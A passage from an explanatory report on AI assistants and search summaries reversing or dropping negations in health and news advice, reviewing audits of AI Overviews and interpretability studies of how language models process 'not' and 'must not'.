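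In one answer, Gemini wrote that the NHS, Britain's public health service, advises people not to start vaping and recommends that smokers use other methods to quit. The NHS does recommend vaping as a way to quit smoking, so the answer reversed its advice for smokers. The clause about smokers contains no "not", but the words "other methods" exclude vaping.

The error could have come from applying a warning too broadly. Health advice on vaping depends on whether a person smokes, because vaping can replace something more harmful for smokers but only adds a risk for non-smokers. If a source warned non-smokers not to start, Gemini could have extended the warning to everyone and then added that smokers should quit in some other way. This is only a guess, because the source page is not publicly known. Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, lists the answer among errors that the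 assistants made "even when citing BBC sources". That suggests Gemini cited the BBC, but it does not identify the article or show that the claim came from it.

The study's overall figures do not show how common such reversals were, because they group reversed medical advice with much smaller mistakes, such as a wrong date. According to Owen, 51% of the answers had significant issues and 19% introduced factual errors. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. Digital Content Next reports that the share of answers with errors in the use of BBC sources ranged from 15% for ChatGPT to 34% for Gemini.

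Some of the reported problems were omissions. When asked whether the nurse Lucy Letby was innocent, Gemini replied that this was for each individual to decide and did not mention her convictions for murder and attempted murder. The reply did not contradict the verdicts, but a reader unfamiliar with the case would not learn that she had been convicted.

A larger study followed in October 2025, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), it tested whether the problems in the BBC study had become less common and whether they occurred elsewhere. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that the assistants misrepresented the news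 45% of the time. The fall from 51% in the BBC study to 45% is weak evidence of improvement, because the second study covered many more countries and languages. In both studies, the broadcasters judged products that compete with them for readers, though they were also well placed to notice errors about their own reporting.

### Google's advice on pancreatic cancer

In January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation of health advice in AI Overviews. Its reporters ran medical searches and showed the results to charities, medical experts and patient groups. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods.

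Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and warned that it could increase patients' risk of dying. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect", according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. She said patients who followed it might not stay well enough to have treatment.

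Google disputed the findings, telling the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". It said that, from what it could assess, the overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. Google also said that the vast majority of AI Overviews are factual and helpful, and that they are as accurate as other search features such as featured snippets, which produced the seizure advice.

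A reputable page linked in an answer may not support the advice, and none of the published accounts cited here identifies the page used for the answer on fat. Repeating the search may not reveal it. The Guardian found that the same search could produce different summaries from different sources at different times.

The investigation also found that some overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Google later removed the overviews for certain liver-test searches, though Android Authority (2026) reports that it did so only for specific phrases, not health searches in general. The removals protect people who type those phrases but don't correct whatever caused the error.

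### Misread, misdirected or remembered

A model could have given the wrong vaping and pancreatic cancer answers because it overlooked a "not", drew on a different source, or relied on what it learned in training. The table gives hypothetical explanations of how each cause could have produced these answers.

| Possible cause | Vaping answer | Pancreatic cancer answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
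| The model misread a negation or its scope | It applied a warning for non-smokers to smokers | It turned advice not to cut out fat into advice to avoid fat | The passage it received contains the correct advice |
| The model used a different source | It summarized the views of someone who opposes vaping | It summarized a page on healthy eating or another illness | The passage contains the advice that the model gave |
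| The model relied on memory | It repeated general warnings about vaping | It repeated general advice to eat less fat | The passage contains neither version, and the model gives the same answer without it |

If a system splits a page badly, the resulting passage can contain the wrong advice, just as a passage from a bad source can. An investigator would need the full page to tell the two causes apart. If the page forbids what the passage seems to recommend, the system lost the prohibition when it split the page.

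Each cause also needs a different remedy. Better handling of negation would fix a misreading, but the model would still repeat the wrong advice if the retriever supplied the wrong page. These two cases show that search and news products have given reversed advice, but without the retrieved passages, it is unclear whether the models reversed their sources.

### How often AI Overviews contradict their sources

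Public cases also don't show how common such errors are, because reporters look for bad answers and publish the worst. A systematic count drew wide attention in November 2026, when Petrova (2026) reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support from the cited sources.

The figure comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, broke the overviews into individual claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages:

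| Result of the comparison | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The cited pages support the claim | 87,204 | 89.0% |
| No cited page mentions the claim | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with one another | 1,367 | 1.4% |

The study counts contradictions separately, and they make up about a quarter of the unsupported claims. At roughly 13 claims per overview, this comes to one contradicted claim for every three overviews. The paper labels the larger group (7.0%) "omitted", meaning that the claims appear in the overviews but are missing from the sources.

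Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the contradictions reversed the polarity of a statement, but their example did. One overview described Artemis II, a crewed NASA mission, as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. Other contradictions could be wrong numbers, names or dates, so the 2.7% figure covers contradictions of all kinds, not just negation errors.

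The comparison is well suited to finding errors from bad splits because it used the full text of the pages. If an overview repeated the seizure list as advice, the hospital's "do not" heading would contradict it. The method is less suited to finding lost warnings because it starts from the claims in the overview.

The 2.7% could be too high or too low. Some cited pages, such as weather forecasts, changed after the search but before the researchers saved them, which made correct claims look wrong. Grok may also have missed some contradictions. Two people checked 20 claims from each of the study's five categories. They agreed with Grok on all 20 contradictions, but found that it had rated one of the 20 "clearly supported" claims too highly. There were 82,933 claims in that category, so an error rate of one in 20 would affect more than 4,000 of them. Twenty claims are too few for a good estimate,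 and many of the errors might call for only a slightly weaker label, but the missed contradictions could still be numerous compared with the 2,609 that Grok found.

The sample is also a poor guide to medical advice. About half the searches concerned sports, and only 74 overviews were about health. The cited pages supported 94.8% of the claims in those 74, the highest share of any topic.

### A much lower rate for health questions

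In *Does the Citation Matter?*, a study of health questions, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found far less support. They submitted 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026 and received an overview for 96.4% of them. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the checkable statements with citations (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation.

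The large gap between 94.8% and 56.7% is not enough evidence that the product changed over five months, because the two studies also used different questions and checking programs. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions, which averaged 44 words, from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with AI. Xu and colleagues used whatever people were searching for at the time. To check statements, Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a small model trained to verify statements against documents. They found it stricter than human reviewers, who judged 67% of a sample of 100 statements to be supported, compared with HallOumi's 54%. The 56.7% includes a correction for this difference.

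Agnoli and colleagues count a statement as unsupported if the cited pages contradict it or never mention it, and they do not count the two cases separately. Their example is of the second kind. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

The HealthBench questions come with doctors' lists of items that a good answer should include and claims that it should avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these lists. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim. However, missing content accounted for 89% of the points that the overviews lost for accuracy, and stated errors for 11%. The lists contain more than twice as many items to include as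 claims to avoid, and the overviews averaged 283 words, so they had many more opportunities to lose points through omission. These grades measure the quality of the advice rather than its agreement with the sources.

The study also offers some evidence on whether the answers come from the cited pages. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Overviews were also no more accurate when the cited pages supported more of their statements. To explain this, Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the pages may be outdated, that Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or that the system may write an answer first and look for matching citations afterwards.

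They could not tell which explanation was right, since that would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval. If the system adds some citations after writing an overview, some of the contradictions that Xu and colleagues counted may involve cited pages that the model never used. Those contradictions would not show that the model misread the pages.

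## How models process "not" and "must not"

Public cases of reversed advice rarely show whether a model processed a "not" incorrectly. Researchers can examine this more directly in open models, whose internal calculations they can record and alter. Two studies from 2026 did so with short questions, and both found that a "not" usually shifts the calculations in the right direction, but often too little to change the answer.

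### What attention heads do

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. It then revises these vectors in a series of layers, about 30 to 50 of them in most of the models discussed here. Each layer has two parts:

- Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the token's vector.
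- A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately.

The model predicts the next word from the vector of the last token, which is a sum:

h = E + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A_L + M_L)

Here E is the token's starting vector, A and M are what the attention heads and the MLP add in each layer, and L is the number of layers. The model converts h into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means that token is more likely to come next.

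Because h is a sum, different layers can have opposing effects, and the answer depends on the total. For example, after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", some heads may raise the score of "dog" while others raise the score of "frog", a word closely associated with "amphibian".

### Right direction, wrong answer

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts, made by wording 162 questions four ways each. One prompt in a pair might begin "An animal that is not an amphibian is", and the other "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is". The researchers chose one correct answer for each prompt, such as "dog" for the first and "frog" for the second.

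Let D(P) be the lead of "dog" over "frog" after prompt P:

D(P) = score of "dog" − score of "frog"

Writing P₊ for the positive prompt and P₋ for the negated one, the study's three measures are:

- Positive accuracy is the share of pairs with D(P₊) < 0, where "frog" correctly wins.
- Negative accuracy is the share with D(P₋) > 0, where "dog" correctly wins.
- Sensitivity is the share with D(P₋) > D(P₊), where the negation moves the scores towards "dog", whichever word wins.

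Suppose "dog" scores 4 and "frog" scores 10 after the positive prompt, while "dog" scores 7 and "frog" scores 8 after the negated one. D rises from −6 to −1, so the pair counts towards sensitivity. The model still gets the negated prompt wrong, because "frog" has the higher score.

All six models showed this pattern. The last column gives negative accuracy after the researchers disabled the attention heads in later layers, an experiment described below.

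| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

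The training history of OLMo 2 suggests that negative accuracy near 50% does not come from guessing. When Zhou and colleagues tested versions saved during training, negative accuracy fell steeply early on, then recovered and levelled off, whereas a model that guessed would have stayed near 50%. The early fall suggests that OLMo 2 first learned to favour the usual answer, possibly because most training text is affirmative.

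The accuracy figures probably exaggerate how often the models would give a wrong answer. Thousands of animals are not amphibians, so a model may divide its probability among dogs, cats, horses and others. "Frog" can then be more probable than "dog" even if the model is much more likely to name some non-amphibian than a frog. The researchers repeated the test with several acceptable answers per prompt, and negative accuracy rose to between 53% and 64%. However, they compared average scores instead of adding up the probabilities of all the correct answers. Some answers were still clearly wrong, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

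Sensitivity, by contrast, is an easy test to pass, because even a tiny shift in the right direction counts. Part of the shift could also come from the word "indeed" in the positive prompt, if that word raises the score of "frog".

### How the model combines "not" with the next words

To find out where the correct shift comes from, Zhou and colleagues traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. In Llama, which has 32 layers, it runs roughly as follows:

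1. Heads in the first few layers copy information about "not" to the negated word. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian" whether the prompt was negated.
2. Heads in the middle layers, around layer 14, carry a combined representation of "not an amphibian" to the last token.
3. MLPs in later layers convert this into specific answers.
4. Heads around layer 17 raise the score of the usual answer, "frog", and often outweigh the correct one.

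The main evidence for the middle and late heads comes from switching them off. The researchers restricted the heads in a few neighbouring layers so that the last token could draw only on itself and the first token, a meaningless start marker. Negative accuracy fell sharply when they did this around layer 14 but rose when they did it around layer 17.

The team also converted the heads' output directly into word scores to see what it contained. After "not gas", the middle heads raised the score of "solid", and after "not in Asia", they raised "America". A separate language model searched the ten highest-scoring words from each of nine layers and found at least one related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples. In over 30%, it found words for the excluded concept among those whose scores the heads lowered most. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models mainly construct a new concept,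 "not Y", and to a lesser extent suppress Y.

Each example had up to 90 words to search, so some matches could be coincidences, especially for a phrase as broad as "not in Asia". Coincidence is less likely to explain why the matches peaked at layer 14, where switching off the heads also did the most damage. The evidence for the MLP step is weaker. The researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features in eight, including one that promoted "Windows" after a request for operating systems that are not open source.

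To measure the harm done by late heads, the team disabled all attention from a chosen layer onwards. This raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%, with little loss on positive prompts. The best starting layer was in the second half of every model. The researchers chose that layer on the same prompts they used to report accuracy, so the gains may be slightly inflated. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so late heads explain only some of the errors.

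Switching off late attention is unlikely to be a practical fix for a summarizer. The test required only one word of output, but a summarizer has to keep drawing on the source as it writes, and it may need the late attention heads to do that.

A head's role can also vary with the text. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), a study of a much older model, also traced negation to a small set of heads. Disabling them made GPT-2 less sensitive to negation on the study's main prompts but moved the score in the opposite direction on another dataset. Heads that matter in a one-line prompt may therefore have a different effect in a long document.

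### Repeating the answer that the question excludes

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including two commercial ones. Its questions exclude a single answer instead of a whole category. For example, "What is the capital of India?" becomes "What is not the capital of India?", and any other city is an acceptable answer.

One study added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing benchmarks, producing 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions, about half of them reserved for testing. It counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation, then checked whether the model gave the same answer when the negation was added.

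| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

Within the Gemma family, larger models repeated themselves less. But the 27-billion-parameter Gemma did better than either commercial model, so size and recency did not guarantee a good result. When models changed their answer, the new answer was usually of the right kind, such as another city.

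Models repeated their original answer more often when they had assigned it a higher probability, though the strength of this link varied between models. Falling back on the same few answers also made repetition more likely. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" whenever a question asks what is not the capital of a country will do well on Spain and badly on France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers compared, models changed their original answer less often when it was also their default answer.

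GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the answers matched, including its own. In a sample of Gemma's answers, its verdicts on repetition agreed with most human reviewers 98% of the time. The sample did not include Luna's own answers, but checking whether two answers both say "New Delhi" leaves little room for favouritism.

A bigger problem is that the questions are odd. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of India, and a person who heard it might assume a slip of the tongue and reply "New Delhi". So some of the repeated answers may be reasonable guesses at what the user meant.

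### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

Yoon and colleagues then examined four of the open models, chiefly Gemma 3 12B, for the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" and others like it. In Gemma, the "not" affects the last token mostly by way of other words, particularly "the capital of". Three changes follow:

- Heads that retrieve the original answer give less weight to "Spain", which lowers the score of "Madrid".
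- Other heads give more weight to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Certain neurons, the individual units of an MLP, raise the scores of favoured cities such as "Paris".

The neurons tend to favour similar candidates whatever the original answer was. They supply a likely alternative regardless of which answer the question excludes, so they can promote the excluded answer.

The same changes occurred when Gemma failed, but they were weaker. In one attention head, the weight on words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model switched to another answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated itself. The researchers then artificially strengthened the changes in 606 failures. Doubling the effect of 256 neurons cut repetition from 100% to 59%, and blocking retrieval of the original answer as well lowered it to 58%.

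The "not" also shifted the last token's vector in a similar direction for different questions, which suggests a general signal to change the answer. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of Gemma's successful cases. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3.5 9B, where the share of original answers rose from 1% to 12% at the layer tested, so this explanation fits Gemma better.

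### Where the two explanations differ

Zhou and colleagues argue that the model processes the negation correctly but that separate late attention heads then override the result. Yoon and colleagues attribute the errors to the negation process itself, which may suppress the original answer too little or promote the wrong alternative.

Both teams could be right about their own questions. "Not gas" suggests a natural alternative, "solid", so a model can construct a fairly definite concept from it. "Not the capital of Spain" could mean any other city in the world, so the model has to choose one. The first team also used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, while the second used models trained to answer users. Neither intervention fixed most of the failures, so there may be causes that both teams missed.

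The link with confidence also lacks a full explanation. Yoon and colleagues found that, in all four models, the heads that retrieve the original answer support it no more strongly when the model fails than when it succeeds.

Both accounts nevertheless suggest that a model is most likely to lose a "not" that contradicts a familiar association. In medicine, "do not cut out fat" would then be riskier to summarize than "do not eat the packaging", because general health advice often recommends eating less fat. Neither study tested such sentences.

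### Training the model to correct itself more strongly

Yoon and colleagues used their findings to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It starts from the change that a negation already makes to the model's word scores and enlarges it:

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

If β is 1, the target is the model's existing scores for the negated question. A larger β exaggerates the change caused by adding "not". The method uses the smallest β, capped at 20, for which some other word beats the original answer by a required margin. In the experiments, this margin was the original answer's lead over the second-highest-scoring word in the question without "not".

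For example, suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, a lead of 4. Negating the question changes the scores to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still wins. Putting "Paris" ahead by 4 requires a β of about 2.67, which gives target scores of 4.67 for "Madrid" and 8.67 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had a larger lead on the original question, "Paris" would need a larger margin.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B to match these targets on one of the six benchmarks, while penalizing any change to its answers on ordinary questions. Repetition fell from 42% to 3% on that benchmark and from 53% to 15% on the other five. The average score on four general ability tests fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

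Simpler training methods also reduced repetition but had side effects. After training on example answers, the model kept giving the same few replies. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, eliminated repetition on the training benchmark, but only 43% of the new answers were of the right kind.

ALiT helped less when the original answer was also the model's favourite alternative, raising the share of changed answers only from 34% to 40%. This would be expected if the method mainly strengthens the existing correction, because strengthening it helps little when it points towards the wrong answer.

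### From "not" to "must not"

These studies used facts rather than rules, but prohibitions addressed to the model itself seem to fail in a similar way. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used 2,500 prompts to study instructions not to use a particular word, such as the obvious answer to a question. The instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability considerably when the model avoided the word, but much less or not at all when the model used it.

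Models can also rely too heavily on the words that mark a rule. In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), adding "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to" to a sentence made models more likely to judge that it expressed an obligation, even for everyday situations labelled as having no obligation. The added phrases were all affirmative, so the study does not show how models treat "must not" or "need not".

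Two audits directly compared models' responses to "should" and "should not". In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Some prompts included the proposal that he should rob the store, and others the proposal that he should not. The model had to reply "agree" or "disagree", then give its reasoning.

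To compare the two wordings, the researchers converted every reply into a verdict on the action:

- Agreeing with "should" counts as endorsing the action.
- Disagreeing with "should not" also counts as endorsing it.
- The other two replies count as not endorsing it.

If p₀ is the share of replies that agree with "should" and p₁ the share that agree with "should not", the endorsement rates are p₀ for the first wording and 1 − p₁ for the second. A consistent model should have similar rates for both, but the rate for four small open models rose from 24% with "should" to 77% with "should not".

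### Could the conversion create the effect?

Converting the results back into agreement makes them look less alarming. The last three rows of this table are hypothetical models added for comparison.

| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Endorsement, "should" | Endorsement, "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 23% | 24% | 77% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 25% | 34% |
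| Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 37% | 21% |
| Ignores "not" | 24% | 24% | 24% | 76% |
| Always disagrees | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always opposes the action | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals whether or not they contained a "not". A model that ignored the word, or one with a strong tendency to answer "disagree", would produce almost the same figures even if it did not endorse robbery. The conversion therefore makes an existing inconsistency look like a surge of support for the action.

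Disagreeing with "he should not" doesn't always mean endorsing the action, since someone who considers it optional can consistently reject both "he should" and "he should not". Elkins and Chun acknowledge this and treat their rates as upper limits. But optional actions explain little of the result, because human reviewers found only one reply out of 198 that described the action as permissible but not required.

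In the same review, 39 of 102 replies that the conversion had counted as endorsements did not endorse the action, and 25 of those 39 opposed it. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 34% of replies across all models endorsed the action under "should" and 26% under "should not". By this measure, the simple negation did not increase endorsement.

Many of the miscounted replies contradicted themselves. In 13% of the reviewed sample, and 32% of the replies from small open models, the reasoning supported the opposite of the stated decision. For example, a model could answer "disagree" to "he should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery is wrong. The format required the decision first, so the model could not reason before answering. The reasoning is more relevant to summaries than the decision is, because summaries are also free text.

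Averages over 14 dilemmas can hide larger swings in individual dilemmas. In one, US commercial models agreed in 40% of replies that the repairman should rob the store, but agreed in only 2% that he should not. If the models had ignored "not", both figures would have been 40%. A general tendency to disagree might explain this result. So might sympathy for the father in the story, which Elkins and Chun discuss.

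The conversion can also mislead in the other direction. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the small models had endorsement rates of 100% under both wordings. Under the paper's formula, this means they always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that he should not. Those answers are consistent, but the paper attributes them to ignoring the negation.

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports a similar jump, from 29% to 80%, for a larger set of small open models. The audit covered 23 models and used the same 14 dilemmas, but its prompts explicitly asked whether the model agreed and told it to think first. It used the same conversion without the human check, so its description of the 80% as effectively endorsing the action needs the same correction.

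Both audits suggest that more reasoning can help. They score each model by the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across four wordings, on a scale from 0 (complete stability) to 1. In the companion audit, this gap was 0.48 for Grok 4.1 without its reasoning mode and 0.23 with it, though other models improved less. Two of the four wordings changed more than the negation, including "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store". Disagreeing with that sentence counts as endorsing robbery, even though the objection might be to abandoning the daughter.

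### From short prompts to summaries

None of these experiments had a model summarize a document. A model can correctly answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" by avoiding "Madrid", but to summarize "Do not drink alcohol", it has to write "alcohol" and keep the "not" with it. If a model suppressed the negated word in a summary as it does in these answers, it would probably omit the ban rather than reverse it. Training such as ALiT could conceivably make this worse because it rewards stronger suppression.

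A summarizer also has the correct sentence in front of it and can copy the wording. This may partly explain why negation errors appeared in only about 0.4% of the sentences in GPT-4's consultation notes, while the models in the question tests failed on 37% to 71% of items. The two figures measure different things, and most sentences in a note contain nothing to reverse, so the question tests can't be used to estimate error rates in summaries.

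However, supplying a text is not enough to prevent the failure. Two of the benchmarks used by Yoon and colleagues ask about invented people and places, so a model has to find the answers in supporting text instead of remembering them. The models repeated the original answer in 30% to 73% of cases on one and 57% to 76% on the other. For questions about well-known facts from PopQA, the largest of the six benchmarks, the range was 32% to 59%. The two benchmarks about invented people and places are the closest to retrieval, though they still involve questions such as "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?"

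Documents also make it harder to tell what a negation applies to. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, showed two small models ten worked examples, then asked them to identify the scope of a "not", "no" or "n't" in a new sentence. Qwen3 4B got 76% right when it had to copy out the affected words, 33% when it had to give only the last one, and none when it had to mark every word with a 0 or a 1. A single accuracy figure for scope therefore reflects the answer format as much as the model's grasp of negation.

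The researchers also tried to capture each task as a vector. They extracted the model's internal activity from the worked examples and inserted it into a prompt that had no examples. With the vector for finding the negation cue, the models solved roughly 80% to 90% of the items they had solved with examples. With the vectors for finding the cue's scope, meaning the words it negates, they solved at most about half. This result fits the idea that a model can detect a "not" without reliably connecting it to the right words, but the test sentences were from product and film reviews, not rules with exceptions.

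The experiments by Zhou and colleagues also covered only explicit negations such as "not" and "cannot", while guidelines often use words such as "avoid" or "contraindicated" to forbid something.

The findings probably apply best to summaries that resemble short questions. Some systems fill in a form with fields such as "recommended painkiller" or "allergies". If a guideline says not to give ibuprofen, a model filling in the painkiller field has to name an alternative or leave the field blank, and it could be biased toward a familiar answer, as in the experiments.

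Researchers could test this by writing pairs of documents that differ only in whether a rule agrees with common advice, then comparing how often models reverse the rule in forms and in ordinary summaries. If familiar associations cause the errors, models should more often reverse rules that contradict common advice. Repeating the test in an open model with the late attention heads switched off would show whether the mechanism found in one-word answers also operates when the model has a source to follow.

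## What training and shortening teach models to leave out

A language model might drop a "not" or an exception for three main reasons. Its training data may have contained too few negations that mattered, its training may have barely penalized the mistake, or a length limit may have left no room for the detail. Studies support parts of all three explanations, but none has directly linked any of them to reversals in summaries.

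### Negation in training data

Negation is common in ordinary English. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts that find it in more than 28% of sentences in books, 27% in conversations, 13% in biomedical papers and about 9% in Wikipedia. Even at Wikipedia's rate, a billion sentences would include about 90 million with a negation. A large model therefore sees many examples of "not" during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict general text.

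Negation is less common in the labelled datasets that researchers use to train and test models on specific tasks than in general English. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) examined eight of these datasets. In seven of them, 0.8% to 16% of sentences contained a negation, compared with 23% to 30% in general English.

They also checked by hand whether removing a negation would change the correct answer. The table shows F1 scores (1 is perfect) on four of the datasets for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

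| Task | Negations that don't affect the answer | Score when negation doesn't matter | Score when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 45.1% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 97.4% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Whether a text answers a question | 97.7% | 0.92 | 0.67 |

A model can ignore nearly every negation in the last two datasets and still do well, so training on them does little to teach it to use "not". But the scores are weak evidence that this caused RoBERTa's errors. Only about 20 of the negations in the last dataset affected the answer. RoBERTa also did much worse on negations that affected the answer in the common-sense questions, where more than half of them did. If a lack of useful examples were the main cause, that drop should have been smaller than the others.

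Neither study counted negations in the datasets that developers use to train summarizers. A more useful number would be how often a negation in the source also appears in the human-written summary, since the model learns from those summaries what to keep.

### A shortcut from "not" to "contradiction"

Some datasets wrongly taught models to treat negation as a sign that one sentence contradicts another. The best-known case is SNLI, a dataset for training models to recognize entailment. To create it, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Many workers wrote the last sentence by adding a negation. For example, one caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the worker wrote that she was not taking money for them.

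Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple program on the workers' sentences without the captions (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It still chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Words such as "nobody" and "no" were among the strongest signs of a contradiction, though no single word was very frequent.

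Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that all 1,784 SNLI examples containing "nobody is" were labelled as contradictions. To break such links between wording and label, Román Jaimes had a language model rewrite the captions so that the same sentence was true of one caption and false of another. After training on these pairs, a small model labelled both versions correctly in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%.

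The habit of using negation words to write contradictions seems to come from how people write under instruction, not from English. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most typical of contradictions were all negations when lay people wrote the sentences, but only one of the top three was a negation when experts wrote them.

This shortcut is well documented, but it explains reversed summaries poorly, because a model that uses it gives "not" too much weight, while a summarizer that drops a "not" gives it too little. The shortcut is a bigger concern for the entailment models that check summaries.

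### Larger models and instruction tuning

In early tests, larger models handled negation worse than smaller ones, which suggests that more text and capacity alone don't fix the problem. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave models unfinished sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", where "painkiller" would be a wrong completion. On an error scale from 0 to 1, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.083 and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training text, which may have made GPT-3 more likely to produce the familiar wrong answer.

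Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, had mixed effects. InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, did slightly worse on the unfinished sentences, at 0.195, but better on five of six tests of classifying pairs of words or sentences. On SNLI examples with an added "not", it was 64% accurate, compared with 27% for GPT-3. Truong and colleagues caution that InstructGPT's training data may have included similar exercises.

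These results are now dated. ChatGPT did well in a small trial by the same team as early as 2023, and in Yoon and colleagues' recent tests, the larger Gemma models did better than the smaller ones. But instruction tuning has not removed the problem. *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation* (Varshney, Raj and colleagues, 2025) found that three tuned models hallucinated considerably on four tasks involving negation, none of which was summarizing.

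The weakness appears to start in pretraining, since Zhou and colleagues found their late attention heads in models without instruction tuning.

### Training on "unsafe" as well as "not"

The form of a negation still affects current models' accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on questions such as whether someone who will "probably" attend a party "might" attend. Changing "Is it incorrect that" to "Is it not correct that" shifted accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from a reasonable misreading, because "Is it not correct that" can sound like a request for agreement. Most of the models also favored "yes" or "no" regardless of negation.

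Earlier training methods concentrated on "not", "n't" and "never". In September 2026, Tan and Blanco tested a wider range of negations. They gave a model one sentence from Wikipedia and trained it to predict whether the next would contain a negation. Their 1.8 million examples covered single words, phrases such as "no longer", and word parts such as the "un-" in "unable".

The table shows accuracy on CondaQA, a set of questions about what negated statements imply. The second row is a control in which the models received extra training on sentence pairs without negation.

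| Extra training | RoBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| Sentences without negation | 63.9% | 51.8% |
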